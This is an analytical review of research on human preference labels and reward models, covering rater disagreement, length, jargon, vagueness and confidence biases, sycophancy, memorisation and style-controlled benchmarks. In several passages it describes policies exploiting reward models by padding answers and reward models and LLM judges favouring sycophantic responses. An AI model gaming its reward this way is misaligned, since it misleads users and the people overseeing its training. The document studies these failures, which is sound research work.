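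The share of comparisons that favoured AI stories ranged from 58% among business students to 2% in a group of critics and professional writers. But these groups read different stories. The business students compared film synopses by average writers with those of a small model, while the critics compared stories from *The New Yorker* with the output of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. This could affect the clusters too, because a property can only help to predict choices if it varies among the stories being compared. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence of a real difference between readers, because both groups judged the same pairs.

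The expert profile may be accurate, but it consists of features that a program can count. A story can range over many topics without developing any of them. A policy rewarded for matching this profile might learn to vary its rhythm and topics, much as policies have learned to write at length.

### Two committees, one paper

Experts might agree more about research than about literary writing, because research claims can be factually wrong. The NeurIPS conference has twice tested how well its reviewers agree by sending the same submissions to two independent committees.

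Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The two committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

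Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers. The formula above then gives a kappa of about 0.34, slightly below the trained readers' figure for prompted fiction. These verdicts came from whole committees, which had at least three reviews for nearly every paper and could discuss them. Some of the disagreement was mild, and the 23.0% falls to 16.0% if papers that a committee had marked as borderline count as agreement.

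The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers to highlight with a talk or a "spotlight" and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The kappa for these picks is about 0.08, the same as for general readers judging the quality of prompted fiction. The committees also considered how many people a paper would interest, which may have added to the disagreement. Still, if depth and originality separate the best papers from the merely competent ones, a reward model would most need the labels that pick out the best papers, and those are the least reliable.

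Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the disagreement in 2014 came from opinion. They split each score into three parts:

score = shared quality + reviewer's offset + individual opinion

The offset is a reviewer's tendency to mark high or low. The variance was 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for individual opinion. With the offset removed, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

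Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating agreement as the goal. Two committees that ranked papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Seven years later, they looked up the papers' citations and found no detectable relation to reviewers' scores among accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05). Among rejected papers, those with higher scores did get more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The narrower range of scores among accepted papers makes any correlation harder to detect, and citations are a rough measure of merit, but the result is consistent with the poor agreement about highlights.

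### Noise, taste and missed points

Two raters may disagree because one was careless, because they want different things, or because one saw a point that the other missed. A developer should respond differently in each case, but a preference label doesn't show which case applies.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which three to five raters compared each pair of ordinary chatbot answers. Excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

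The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and noted the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. The amount of detail came up most often, in 38% and 44% of cases, even though raters favour longer answers on average. Formatting came up in 20% and 32%, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. In 10% of cases, the answers assumed different levels of knowledge, which can change what counts as an insight.

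Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve taste or unclear prompts, and that treating them as noise is a mistake. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the answers, and agreed only moderately with one another when they labelled the same examples (kappa about 0.6). Their categories can also hide cases where one rater missed something. If one rater likes a long answer because it looks thorough, and another sees that it never addresses the question, the researchers could easily label the disagreement "verbosity".

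Asking the same rater about the same pair twice would separate noise from stable differences of opinion. Raters who contradict themselves as often as they contradict others are unreliable. The estimate by Cortes and Lawrence can't separate noise from stable opinion, because their "individual opinion" includes both a reviewer's settled views and passing influences such as mood. A survey of authors by Beygelzimer and colleagues is more telling. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. They presumably knew the work better than any reviewer, so their disagreement more likely came from differences in what they value than from ignorance.

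Collecting more labels reduces noise, because careless errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove differences of taste. A reward model trained on averaged labels learns the majority's taste and applies it to everyone. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a reward model that predicted helpfulness on a five-point scale scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, and still 1.22 points apart when they didn't. They got better results by training reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number, which made contested pairs easier to identify.

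Taking a majority vote can make the labels worse when raters usually miss the points that make an answer deeper. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of recognising the deeper answer and otherwise picks the more polished one. A majority of 19 such raters, judging independently, would choose the deeper answer in only about 19% of pairs, compared with 40% for a single rater. Three people who usually understand the question would be far more useful.

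### How disagreement limits accuracy

Disagreement among raters also limits how accurate a reward model can appear. If 70% of raters prefer answer A, a model that always predicts A will match a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, and no model can do better on that pair. Across a whole dataset, the highest possible accuracy is the average share of raters who prefer the more popular answer in each pair.

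Kappa only gives a range for this ceiling. The trained readers' kappa for the quality of prompted excerpts was 0.41, which means that two readers agree on about 70% of pairs if chance agreement is 50%. If all the readers agree on 41% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, the best possible model would be right on the 41% and on half of the remaining 59%, or about 70% in total. If every pair instead divides the readers 82 to 18, the best model would be right 82% of the time. In general, the ceiling lies between (1 + κ)/2 and (1 + √κ)/2. For the general readers' kappa of 0.08, that is between 54% and 64%.

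Accuracy should be judged against these limits. Even a score as low as 65% would be about as good as possible on labels from those general readers. A model that scores near the limit may still not have learned what the raters value. The crude detector of AI prose described earlier, for example, would score about 73% on the trained readers' labels, not far from the best possible result.

The ceiling applies to measured accuracy, and a model can learn more than its score shows. If the disagreement is mostly noise, a reward model trained on enough pairs could predict the shared preference better than any single rater does. Testing the model against majority votes would make this visible, because the ceiling would be higher. If trained readers split 82 to 18 on every pair, using the majority vote of three raises the ceiling from 82% to about 91%. If general readers split 64 to 36 on every pair,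 using the majority vote of 19 raises it from 64% to about 90%.

A developer could therefore get almost equally predictable labels from a few experts or from a crowd. But on the prompted excerpts, the crowd would tend to prefer AI writing and the experts would tend to prefer human writing, and predicting either group's labels accurately wouldn't show which group was right.

Developers can also raise the ceiling by discarding pairs on which raters disagree, as HelpSteer2 did with the most contested examples in its original release. This removes careless labels, but it may also remove pairs in which one rater noticed something the others missed.

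## What do reward models learn from these ratings?

A reward model can predict labels about as well as the labels allow and still rely on the wrong features, as a crude detector of AI prose would. This is partly because raters often reward length and confidence themselves. But a reward model can also learn to reward length from raters who don't care about it, and a small linear model shows how.

### Credit for length that no rater gave

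Suppose that raters care only about an answer's substance, S, and judge it perfectly. Length, L, has a correlation of ρ with S, because people with more to say usually write more. Both are on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model measures length exactly but gets only a blurred view of substance:

V = S + error

The error is random and unrelated to S or L. The reliability λ is the share of the variance in V that comes from substance. λ is 1 if the reward model measures substance perfectly and close to 0 if it detects almost none. Since S has variance 1, V has variance 1/λ.

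The reward model has to predict the raters' verdict, S, from V and L. The best linear prediction is aV + bL, with weights that satisfy two equations:

a/λ + bρ = 1

aρ + b = ρ

The first makes the prediction's covariance with V match that of S, and the second does the same for L. Solving them gives

weight on visible substance: a = (1 − ρ²) / (1/λ − ρ²)

weight on length: b = ρ(1/λ − 1) / (1/λ − ρ²)

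With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, the weights are 0.75 on visible substance and 0.125 on length, so improving an answer's substance by one standard deviation raises its reward as much as six standard deviations of padding. With λ = 0.25, the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, and the same improvement raises the reward only as much as half a standard deviation of padding. The reward model therefore rewards length even though no rater valued it, and does so more when substance is harder to see. This is a particular worry for depth, which is harder to see than a refusal or a wrong date.

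The weight on length makes the predictions more accurate, because length carries some information about S that V lacks. If all these quantities are normally distributed, a reward model with λ = 0.25 would pick the better answer in 72% of pairs using both inputs, but in only 67% using visible substance alone. Training and testing on such pairs therefore both favour using length, even though a policy can later exploit this by padding its answers.

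More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Statisticians call the shrinking of the first weight attenuation bias. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) illustrates it with points on a straight line. Errors in the horizontal measurement spread the points sideways, which makes the fitted line too shallow. In tests on neural networks, *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that controlling for a noisily measured variable removed only part of the bias caused by leaving it out, and that the remaining bias stayed the same as the dataset grew.

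By contrast, random mistakes by raters make the verdicts harder to predict but leave the ratio between the two weights roughly unchanged, so cleaner labels alone wouldn't remove the credit for length. A reward model that reads answers more accurately would reduce that credit, as would data in which longer answers aren't usually deeper, since length gets no weight when ρ = 0.

This is a simplification. Real reward models learn from wins and losses, respond to many features at once, and probably misread substance systematically as well as randomly. Real raters also reward length directly, which would increase the weight on length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a reward model's reliance on a feature by a similar linear fit, and point out that the result changes with the set of answers used to measure it, so the weight isn't a fixed property of the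 reward model.

As with human raters, the effects of length and substance need separate tests. A reward model could respond strongly to both, so evidence of a length bias doesn't show that the model is insensitive to substance.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) varied five features separately: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing these two versions is fairer than comparing the exaggerated one with the original, because both have any side effects of rewriting. Four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork collection of preference pairs, scored the two versions. Three people also judged each pair, by majority vote.

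On average, the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs. People mostly preferred the shorter version, choosing the longer one in 33.7% of pairs. They could compare the two versions, unlike the evaluators who gave padded reviews higher marks.

The reward models chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 20.9% of the time. A reward model that ignored jargon would choose that version about half the time, so the result does not suggest that the models preferred jargon, only that they failed to penalise it as people did. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, about as often as would be expected if the two sets of choices were unrelated.

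The reward models favoured structure most often, choosing the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. But people had much the same preference, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of pairs. The reward models also favoured sycophantic versions slightly less often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested LLM judges, which chose the sycophantic versions about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

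These percentages measure how often a feature decides which response the reward model prefers, but give little information about how much the feature adds to the score. A reward model that gave lists a tiny bonus could favour them in nearly every pair here and still score a good plain answer far above a bad list. The length and structure results therefore show only that the reward models are sensitive to surface features.

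Bharadwaj and colleagues traced the preferences to a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer was structured, it had won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it had won 54.4%. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. They may be right, but training pairs differ in many ways at once, which hides the effect of any single feature, while the test pairs differ in little besides the feature being tested. A modest weight on a feature could therefore produce a slight imbalance in the training pairs and a lopsided result in the test pairs without any amplification. For jargon, the reward models' 47.5% is lower than the 54.4% in the training data.

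### Vague answers that sound comprehensive

The vagueness pairs are the most relevant to depth. The 100 questions were about research on language processing, and people wrote 78 of them. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a vague answer that touched on many aspects without explaining any, and another of roughly the same length that explained the most relevant aspect in detail. The reward models scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half.

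One question was how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. People preferred an answer that described what newer language models had made possible and how researchers trained them. The reward models preferred one that covered data, methods, evaluation, applications and challenges in about a phrase each. That answer resembles answer A to the retailer.

Here the substance changed while the length stayed about the same, so the result is evidence of insensitivity to substance, though not conclusive evidence. The researchers judged these pairs themselves, since the questions required expertise, and they knew what they were testing. Asking how a field has studied something arguably invites a broad answer. In the published example, the vague answer also labels each of its topics, while the specific one is in continuous prose, so a preference for structure may explain part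 of the result.

The reward models could learn the distinction. After further training on pairs that penalised vagueness, their disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points. This makes it more likely that the original training data did too little to favour specific answers.

### Confidence, justified or not

Expressed confidence is a good test case because it deserves credit in some answers but not others. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench and added a line with a random confidence score, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3, along with a prompt explaining the scale. They then compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in this score.

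They tested a reward model and a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the policy still yields an implicit score for each answer. Both models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether RewardBench labels the answer as the better or the worse of its pair.

Extra credit for confidence is reasonable when the answer is right, but a reward model that took quality into account should have favoured the less confident copy of a wrong answer. In another version of the test, Leng and colleagues gave the better answer a low confidence score and the worse one a high score. The models then chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores. This is stronger evidence than the test with identical copies, because an uninformative number outweighed a real difference in quality.

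Policies trained on preferences also express more confidence. Leng and colleagues asked two models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions, before and after preference training. The models used much of the scale before training but mostly gave high scores afterwards. This is better evidence than Hosking and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 with Command, because it compares each model with its own earlier version.

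However, calibration can improve even as a model becomes more confident. In the main experiment by Leng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered directly, and ordinary reinforcement learning brought its stated confidence closer to its accuracy on four of the six test sets. Its accuracy also rose on all four, which probably helped.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 rankings at the time, respond to hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five favoured a wrong answer without the hedge over the same answer with it. When the hedge was added to the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at choosing that answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

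Some of the newer reward models partly adjust the credit they give for confidence depending on the answer, though not by much. Fein and colleagues also added labels of low, medium or high confidence, and checked whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on questions it could get right. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model, 0.07 to 0.27 for three others and essentially zero for the oldest.

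### When a reward model knows the right answer

Fein and colleagues tested whether an answer's length affects how well reward models tell correct answers from wrong ones. For each school maths problem, they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words), and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored each correct version above the wrong answer. If length didn't matter, the concise and wordy versions would score above the wrong one equally often.

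The oldest model performed near chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. The linear model would predict this reversal because its weight on length has the same sign as ρ. If the longer answer in the training data is usually the worse one, the weight is negative and length lowers an answer's score.

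Reward models can be sycophantic even on questions they otherwise score correctly. For each reward model, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which it gave the correct answer the highest score. When they added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, the models favoured the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

Difficulty judging substance can't fully explain this, because the same reward model had identified the correct answer a moment earlier. One possible explanation is that a reward model learns how much weight to give agreement from all its training pairs, including many it couldn't judge on substance, and then applies that weight even when it can identify the correct answer. If so, making it better at recognising deep answers might not be enough to make it reward them.

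### Exceptions learned by heart

Pairs in which the shorter or plainer answer won should teach a reward model that length isn't what matters. But the model can also memorise these pairs one by one, without learning anything that applies to others.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this with PRISM, which Chen and colleagues analysed, and a second dataset, Community. For each dataset, they trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets, with every pair included in 20 and left out of 5. They then compared how well the models predicted each pair with and without having trained on it. If the models predict a pair well only after training on it, they have memorised it, but if they predict it well either way, some general rule covers it.

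The researchers automatically labelled each answer for 84 features, such as length, politeness and signs of emotion, and estimated which ones explained the results. The general rules that the reward models learned included favouring longer and more complex answers. The models tended to get unseen pairs right when the longer or more complex answer had won, and had to memorise pairs in which it had lost. They also tended to get unseen pairs right when the winner complied with the request, and had to memorise pairs in which the winner refused. In PRISM, the winners in the most heavily memorised pairs were typically brief, sometimes a single word.

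So a few good examples may do little to teach a reward model to prefer depth. Suppose someone adds the retailer pair to a dataset, with answer B as the winner. The reward model could learn that B beat A and still score the next long, generic answer above a short, incisive one.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models memorised accidental features of how people had built the datasets. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of them had written the two answers. The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they must have picked up each one's writing habits. Similarly, expert readers' judgments of fiction tracked a recognisable AI style. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards varied with how typical an answer was of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but reached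 0.2–0.4 for some language models.

The reward models also fitted training pairs best when raters had strongly preferred one answer. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory, since close and difficult pairs would be more worth memorising. This finding is less convincing because their training objective for PRISM took the strength of each preference into account, so it partly favoured this result. But the pattern also appeared in Community, where the objective did not use that information directly.

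The evidence has other limits. The main experiments used a model with only about a billion parameters, although a reduced rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Each pair had only five held-out runs, so individual estimates are noisy. Above all, nobody checked whether the brief winners had more substance than the answers they beat. Some may have won because one person wanted a short reply. The study gives good evidence that length and compliance carry over to new pairs, but only indirect evidence that substance doesn't.

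### Training on half an answer

If reward models learned to follow arguments, training them on only the first half of each answer should make them worse. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both answers in each training pair to the same fraction of their original length and kept the original labels. They trained reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small language model, on three public datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives the models' overall accuracy in per cent.

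| Training data | Whole answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |

Reward models trained on half of each answer were about as accurate overall as those trained on whole answers, and with the RLHFlow data they were more accurate. But accuracy in individual categories changed a lot. With the Skywork data, cutting answers to 40% of their length raised accuracy on reasoning from 70% to 81% but lowered it on ordinary chat from 81% to 70%. With the RLHFlow data, cutting them to half raised accuracy on reasoning from 60% to 84%. Gains that large from deleting text suggest something was wrong with the original training, or that small reward models vary a lot from one run to the next.

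The cut also leaves most surface features in place. Half of a long answer is still longer than half of a short one, and the tone, formatting and writer's style usually show from the start. A reward model that relied on these features would perform almost as well on the cut answers as on the full ones.

But neither would one that recognised good answers early. An answer that starts well often continues well, and B's first sentence contains its main point to the retailer. So these results show that a reward model gains little accuracy on the training labels or the benchmark from the later parts of an answer, but not that it ignores substance. Such a model could misjudge an answer whose argument looks sound until a late step fails.

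The second half did matter in another test by Qi and colleagues. They used a model's implicit DPO scores to predict which answer had won, and the predictions improved as they gave the model more of each answer.

### Scoring an answer without the question

Since depth depends on the question, it matters whether a reward model uses the question at all. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on maths problems by deleting the question, altering its numbers, replacing it with a different question, or cutting steps from the solution. Deleting the question generally changed the reward models' scores least. Altering the numbers changed them much more, as did cutting the solution down to its final answer.

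They also used the reward models to choose the best of several solutions. With a strong 7-billion-parameter maths model, the average score on four test sets was 64.4% without selection. Using a small reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions raised this to 66.5% when the reward model was given the question, and to 66.1% when it wasn't. The question seems almost irrelevant here, but the reward model added only about two points even with it.

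The difference is easier to see with a weaker policy. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 24.8% without selection. Using the reward model to choose the best of eight responses raised this to 35.2% when the reward model was given the question and 32.2% when it wasn't, so removing the question cut the gain by nearly a third. With a different question, the score fell to 24.0%, slightly worse than no selection.

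Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess coherence more than true reasoning quality. But the result with the wrong question shows that the models compare the solution with the question when they have one. A maths solution tends to restate the relevant numbers, and a reader can often find an error in the working without seeing the problem. The candidate solutions also all answered the same question, so the models could often rank them by internal soundness alone.

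The experiment therefore shows how much a reward model can achieve without the question, but it doesn't show that the model is insensitive to substance. These reward models were also trained on labels of correct and incorrect solutions, not on human preferences. Neglecting the question could do more harm when a reward model rates open-ended advice. Answer A is coherent throughout, and its weakness appears only when someone compares it with what the retailer asked.

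There is also evidence that reward models respond to content. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's requirements with one that doesn't. The reward models' preferences persisted after a language model reworded every answer while keeping its meaning, so they didn't depend on particular phrases. However, the preferred answers shared considerably more words with the list of things the user wanted. In the art questions, they scored 0.317 on an overlap measure, compared with 0.179 for the others. A reward model could therefore do well by detecting whether an answer covers the right topics. That is a form of sensitivity to substance, but an answer can mention every topic on the list without explaining any of them, much like the vague answers that GPT-4o wrote for Bharadwaj and colleagues.

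## What remains when length and style are held equal?

Researchers can hold surface features such as length and formatting equal in a test to see how well a reward model judges substance without them. They can also try to hold these features equal in training so that the model stops relying on them.

The linear model of length and substance predicts different accuracy for ordinary pairs of answers and pairs of equal length. When the reward model measured substance poorly (λ = 0.25, ρ = 0.5), it picked the better of two ordinary answers 72% of the time. Among answers of equal length, the variance of substance shrinks from 1 to 0.75, while the variance of the error stays at 3. The correlation between visible and true substance is then √(0.75/3.75), or about 0.45, which gives an accuracy of about 65%.

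That 65% doesn't depend on how much weight the reward model gives to length, because the two answers in each pair are equally long. Removing the weight would stop a policy from earning reward by padding, but it wouldn't improve the reward model's judgment of matched pairs, which would require detecting differences in substance more accurately.

### Two correct texts, one of them more creative

*Beyond Correctness* introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a dataset meant to provide this kind of matched test. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, including fiction, poetry, advertising and functional documents. Two creative-writing instructors outlined the tasks, and 20 language models wrote five texts for each. An automatic screen then discarded about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the instructions.

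Eleven professional annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A text earned a 3 if it was original and fit to publish, a 2 if it was competent but predictable, and a 1 if it was formulaic. The guidelines for non-fiction also included whether a text went beyond description to analyse causes, meanings or connections, which is close to depth. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart.

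These checks are weaker than they sound. When three people choose between two texts, at least two always agree unless someone calls a tie. The paper reports no kappa, so we can't estimate how accurate a perfect model could appear. The lengths don't match well either. Winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and losing ones 840. A few very long winners explain much of this gap, but the median winner was still longer (962 words against 792). However, the annotators saw clear differences in quality, since English winners averaged 2.9 points and losers 1.6.

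The table shows how often each reward model preferred the winning text, in per cent.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
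| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Average of 14 LLM judges | Prompted | 55.5 | 52.0 |

*Beyond Correctness* treats the scalar models' average of 52.7% as no better than chance, but one model scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, which is far above chance. The English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma are identical in seven of the eight genres. This is very unlikely for two different models, so it is probably a copying error. Leaving out both models raises the scalar average only slightly, to 54.7%.

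The generative reward models averaged about 65%, and much of their lead comes from one model. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% for generative reward models in general, but this is the English score of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B alone. A model of the same size from the same series scored 25 points lower, although it also writes out its reasoning. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 44.7% for RRM-7B, another reward model that reasons before its verdict. Reasoning evidently isn't enough for a high score, and the results don't explain why the best model did so well.

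The LLM judges, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged in accuracy from 42.0% (OpenAI's o3 in Chinese) to 68.7% (ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro in English). Judges with more reasoning ability were not noticeably more accurate.

The results by genre don't look like guessing, even though the average is near 50%. Some of the extreme figures are noise, such as AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which appears to be two correct choices out of eleven. Chinese promotional writing is a more reliable case, since the percentages imply just over a hundred pairs. All 14 judges preferred the annotators' favourite less than half the time there, and the average was 38%. Judges that couldn't tell the texts apart would have been right about half the time, so these judges were detecting a difference. They tended to prefer the texts that annotators had found formulaic, which means training a policy on their verdicts would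 be worse than training it on random ones.

### Easy, normal and hard pairs

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, set style against correctness on purpose. They collected a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, maths and safety. For safety prompts, the right answer helps with a harmless request or refuses a harmful one. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers and produced each in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, lists and bold type. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

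- **Easy:** the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A preference for elaborate answers helps on easy pairs, hurts on hard pairs and makes no difference on normal ones. Accuracy on normal pairs therefore measures how well a reward model detects errors, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy measures how much style affects its judgments. The model with the best average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones.

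In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to a copy that wrongly said "entanglement", and 4.66 to the wrong copy with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct sentence had a 50.2% chance of beating the plain wrong one and a 45.5% chance of beating the padded one. The padding raised the score by only 0.19, but this was enough to reverse the ranking because the error had lowered it by only 0.01.

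The hard pairs are arguably a little unfair. In the general-knowledge set, the concise right answers average 40 tokens (words or word fragments), while the detailed wrong ones average more than 400. Someone might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence. All the pairs also test correctness or safety, so a high score is weak evidence that a reward model prefers depth.

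*RM-Bench* helps in interpreting the writing test. RM-Mistral-7B scored only 34.9% on hard pairs but was the best scalar model on WritingPreferenceBench in both languages. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 54.9% on hard pairs (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *DynaCF*) but was the worst in Chinese and joint worst in English. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B came between them on both tests. This is weak evidence, since it covers only three models and one English figure is in doubt. But the winning stories and essays tended to be longer, so the best scalar result may partly reflect a preference for length.

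### Taking style out of the votes

Public leaderboards have the same problem, because they rank chatbots by popular vote. Visitors to Chatbot Arena put a question to two unnamed chatbots and choose the better answer. The site then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one strength β for each chatbot. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), added a term for style:

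P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βA − βB + γz)))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference affects the vote. For length, z starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (0.02). The full version has similar terms for headings, lists and bold type. The fit estimates all the β and γ values together, and each β then stands for a chatbot's strength if both answers had the same style.

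Correcting for length and style changed the rankings noticeably. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a far larger effect than any other style feature.

Because each chatbot has its own β, the length effect depends on whether a chatbot wins more often when its answer is longer than usual relative to its opponent's. Those may also be the questions on which it had more to say. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their analysis as observational and noting that step-by-step explanations could make an answer both longer and better. In such cases, correcting for length removes credit that the answer deserved.

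The correction also doesn't remove the effects of features that nobody thought to measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the list, but a chatbot that sounds authoritative without using more words would still benefit. Even with a complete list, β would only measure how often people choose a chatbot's answers at equal style, so insight that voters overlook wouldn't raise its corrected ranking.

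### Taking style out of the training

Researchers can correct a leaderboard's ranking for length and style after the votes are in, but a reward model has to score each new answer without that correction. One remedy is to train it on counterfactual pairs, in which one answer is a copy of the other with a single feature changed. If the copy is padded and labelled as the loser, the model learns not to reward padding. It learns something about substance from pairs that penalise vagueness, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

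A few hundred preference pairs can change how a reward model treats formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) started with 71,600 pairs from which all bold type had been removed. A reward model trained on these preferred the bold copy of an otherwise identical answer in 57.5% of 200 test pairs. Adding roughly 500 pairs in which the bold copy was labelled better raised this to 88%. A similar number of pairs with the opposite label might remove such a bias. There is little reason to expect that 500 examples would be enough to teach a preference for depth, because depth takes a different form in each answer, while bold type is easy to detect and always looks the same.

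In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) kept the existing training pairs but changed how much each one counts. They trained a reward model on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork collection, then sampled many slightly altered copies of it and measured which errors were correlated across the copies. If copies that do badly on a training pair also tend to do badly on *RM-Bench*'s hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on hard comparisons. They used these correlations to calculate weights meant to improve hard accuracy and worsen easy accuracy, then retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, so they swapped the winner and loser in those pairs.

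Averaged over five runs, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The gap shrank from 45 points to 17, so the reward model relied much less on style. Accuracy on normal pairs fell from 70.6% to 69.1%, so the model was no better at identifying the right answer.

The general-knowledge questions show this most clearly. Easy accuracy fell by 25 points and hard accuracy rose by 36, until both were about 66%. Normal accuracy rose by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. On code, the reward model's accuracy at equal style was barely better than chance, at 52.2% before reweighting and 52.9% after.

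The method also lowered normal accuracy from 92.2% to 75.4% on requests that sound alarming but are harmless. These requests call for a full reply rather than a refusal, and because refusals are usually short, length had been a useful clue. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. They then tried separate targets for each subject, which reduced easy accuracy less but lowered the *RewardBench 2* score by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. They used *RM-Bench* both to set the weights and to judge the result, so the gains on hard pairs are probably somewhat overstated.

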